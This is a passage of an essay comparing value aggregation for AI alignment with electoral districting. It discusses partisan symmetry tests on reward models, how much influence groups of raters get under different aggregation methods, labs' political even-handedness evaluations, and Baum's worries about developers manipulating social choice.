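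A developer can test for partisan symmetry by exchanging the sizes of two value groups. If 60 raters hold view X and 40 hold view Y, the developer can weight their judgements as if the numbers were reversed, repeat every later step (including any clustering), and count how often each view prevails. Y should prevail as often with 60% as X did with 60%. The developer can observe the result by running the training again, or at least refitting the reward model, whereas a court judging a map has to imagine it.

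This test can also reveal a bias that didn't come from the raters. Suppose the original language model gives X's answer 80% of the time, and the developer trains it with the usual penalty (β = 1) for moving away from the original. Training then multiplies the original odds of 4 to 1 by the ratio of X's raters to Y's raters.

| Raters who hold view X | Model gives X's answer | Model gives Y's answer |
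|---|---|---|
| 60% | 85.7% | 14.3% |
| 50% | 80.0% | 20.0% |
| 40% | 72.7% | 27.3% |

When 60% of the raters support X, it gets 86% of the answers, but Y gets only 27% with the same support. By the formula for partisan bias, X has an advantage of 29 points even though the developer pooled the judgements fairly. The advantage comes from the original model, much as geography produces partisan bias in Florida.

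A developer can also plot each group's influence against its size, as the seats-votes curve does for parties. The next table shows how often a group gets its preferred answer, assuming two groups with opposite and equally strong preferences and an original model that favours neither.

| Method | Group is 10% | Group is 30% | Group is 50% | Group is 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always give the highest-scoring answer | 0% | 0% | tie | 100% |
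| Match the majority labels of three random raters | 2.8% | 21.6% | 50% | 78.4% |
| Match the raters' own shares | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| Serve the worst-off group (MaxMin) | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

All four methods are symmetric, so we can't tell them apart by swapping the groups' sizes. The developer has to decide how much a group's influence should grow with its size. MaxMin gives one person in ten as much influence as the other nine together. That may be right when a decision threatens the smaller group's basic interests, but it is hard to justify for a question of taste.

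To address Baum's worry about convenient choices, the developer needs something like an ensemble of neutral maps. The developer could vary the number of groups, the assignment of raters, the treatment of disagreement and the cut-off, then record how the system would behave under each combination. If the chosen design favours the developer's own views more than nearly all the others do, the developer should have to explain why. Huang and colleagues mention some alternatives to their choices, such as keeping every statement but giving more weight to those with higher scores.

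As with maps, someone must decide which designs belong in the comparison, and a developer could still pick the most favourable one within the normal range. Testers can also miss a problem if they don't search hard enough. An and Du describe this happening with auctions designed by machine learning, where researchers search for false bids that would benefit a bidder. If the search is weak, an auction that people can exploit looks safe. A developer that tries only a few ways of regrouping people could make the same mistake.

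Utah's experience is a reason to use several measures and to choose them before anyone sees the results. A developer could commit to publishing the result of the symmetry test, the influence of the smallest protected group, and the effect of splitting or merging groups. If only one score counted, the developer could design the system to do well on that score.

The people who choose the groups should also be different from those who gain from them. There is no sign that Anthropic's researchers used their choices to get a particular constitution, but the company had an interest in the result, and its staff helped make most of the choices. Baum warns that a company could use a biased process to appear ethical, much as authoritarian governments use sham elections. As a safeguard, the developer could commit to a formula before an outside body chooses the groups. That body would need to be as independent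 as a good redistricting commission.

### Checking the answers instead

The laboratories have so far published a different kind of test, which checks whether their chatbots treat the political left and right alike. Anthropic and OpenAI each described one in late 2025. Anthropic's test gives a model the same task from two opposing viewpoints, such as arguing for a policy and arguing against it. Another model then compares how well the replies help, whether they acknowledge opposing views and whether they refuse the task. OpenAI's test uses questions on the same topic worded with different political slants, and checks the replies for signs of bias, such as one-sided coverage or political opinions that the model presents as its own.

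These tests resemble May's neutrality condition because they swap the sides and check whether both are treated the same. They need no information about the raters and can detect bias from any source, including the original model.

But these tests don't check how the developer combined people's values. A model might pass because its developer trained it separately to be even-handed about politics, while a skewed grouping of raters still determines how it answers questions about religion or raising children. A model could also fail even if the pooling was fair, because 70% of the raters leaned the same way. The tests also mostly compare left with right, so they reveal little about disputes that don't follow that division.

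Even-handedness is also a standard the laboratories chose themselves. Baum would call it a predetermined ethical view, because they apply it whatever people's combined values turn out to be.

### Where the comparison with districts weakens

American elections are usually contests between two parties, but people's values divide them differently from one question to the next. Suppose 60% of people are on the winning side of each of five questions. If their answers are unrelated, only about 1% of people lose all five, but if the same people are outvoted every time, 40% do. Partisan fairness is much more urgent in the second case, so a developer should find out how strongly people's answers to different questions are correlated before deciding which groups need protection.

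*Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) treats AI alignment as choosing one policy for many questions from a sample of people's judgements. For yes-or-no questions, Qiu proved that the policy that agrees with the most judgements in a large enough sample comes close to maximising average agreement in the whole population. The sample has to be larger when the possible policies are more varied. More data can therefore bring a system closer to what most people want on each question, but it doesn't help people who are regularly outvoted. When questions have three or more possible answers, Qiu proved that no method can meet several reasonable conditions at once, a result similar to Kenneth Arrow's theorem about ordinary elections.

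A legislature can give 40 of its 100 seats to a party with 40% of the vote, but a chatbot usually gives one answer at a time. Conitzer and colleagues suggest choosing a few answers that together represent people's views and listing them in one reply. This could work well for a question about a political controversy, but it would be little use to a self-driving car that has to choose a speed.

They also consider building separate systems for different groups, just as friends who can't agree on dinner can go to different restaurants. This would give more people what they want, but it might divide them unnecessarily, and the systems could conflict. It also wouldn't help a national government that needs one system for everybody.

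The case for anonymity is weaker for AI systems than for elections. Conitzer and colleagues point out that a developer might reasonably give more weight to experienced raters, or less to people who have influenced one another. Giving extra weight to experience is probably sensible when raters are judging medical advice, though in an election it would amount to Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes.

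Equal treatment of views can also conflict with accuracy. If 40% of raters believe a false claim about vaccines, a system that gave them a proportional share of the answers would give false answers 40% of the time. Conitzer and colleagues cite research suggesting that input from diverse people generally makes collective answers to factual questions more accurate. That is a good reason to include many kinds of people, but the answers should be judged by whether they are true, not by whether each group had its share. Paired prompts have the same problem when one of the two requests rests on a false claim, because equally supportive replies would mislead the user who made it.

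A developer therefore has to decide which questions are about facts and which are about values. Political opponents often disagree about this too, so the decision can also favour one side.

### Doing without aggregate values

Baum thinks manipulation may be a reason to rely less on social choice. A designer could instead use an ethical theory that doesn't depend on what people value, such as a form of utilitarianism that maximises the happiness people experience. Nobody could bias such a system by regrouping people or changing their opinions. But its designers could still bias it, and outsiders might manipulate it by altering how much happiness some beings can feel.

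In the 2020 paper, he argued that the choice between the two approaches can matter less than decisions that arise in both. A self-driving car might save energy because its designers gave future generations standing in a vote or counted their happiness. If the designers left future people out, the car might pollute more under either approach.

Social choice still has some support from the idea that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. Baum accepts the idea's appeal but thinks social choice can at most reduce how much designers impose their own views.

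His other alternative is a hybrid, in which an AI system would mainly maximise total happiness but follow people's combined values wherever doing so wouldn't significantly reduce it. This would limit the damage from a gerrymandered grouping, roughly as constitutional rights limit what an unfairly elected legislature can do. People would still have a good deal of influence over other decisions. The designers would have to decide how to measure happiness and what counts as a significant reduction.

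Chatbot developers arguably already use a hybrid, although not a utilitarian one. They train models on people's judgements but also set standards, such as political even-handedness, that don't depend on what the raters prefer. In 2024, Baum advised researchers to prepare safeguards against manipulation and to deploy them once AI social choice systems significantly affected the world. If ordinary chatbots count as such systems, that condition has probably been met.

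A hybrid must also specify which questions to settle by people's values and which by fixed principles. A developer that disliked the public's answer to a question could reassign that question to the fixed principles, so the reasons for comparing designs and for keeping the choice away from people who stand to gain from it apply here too.
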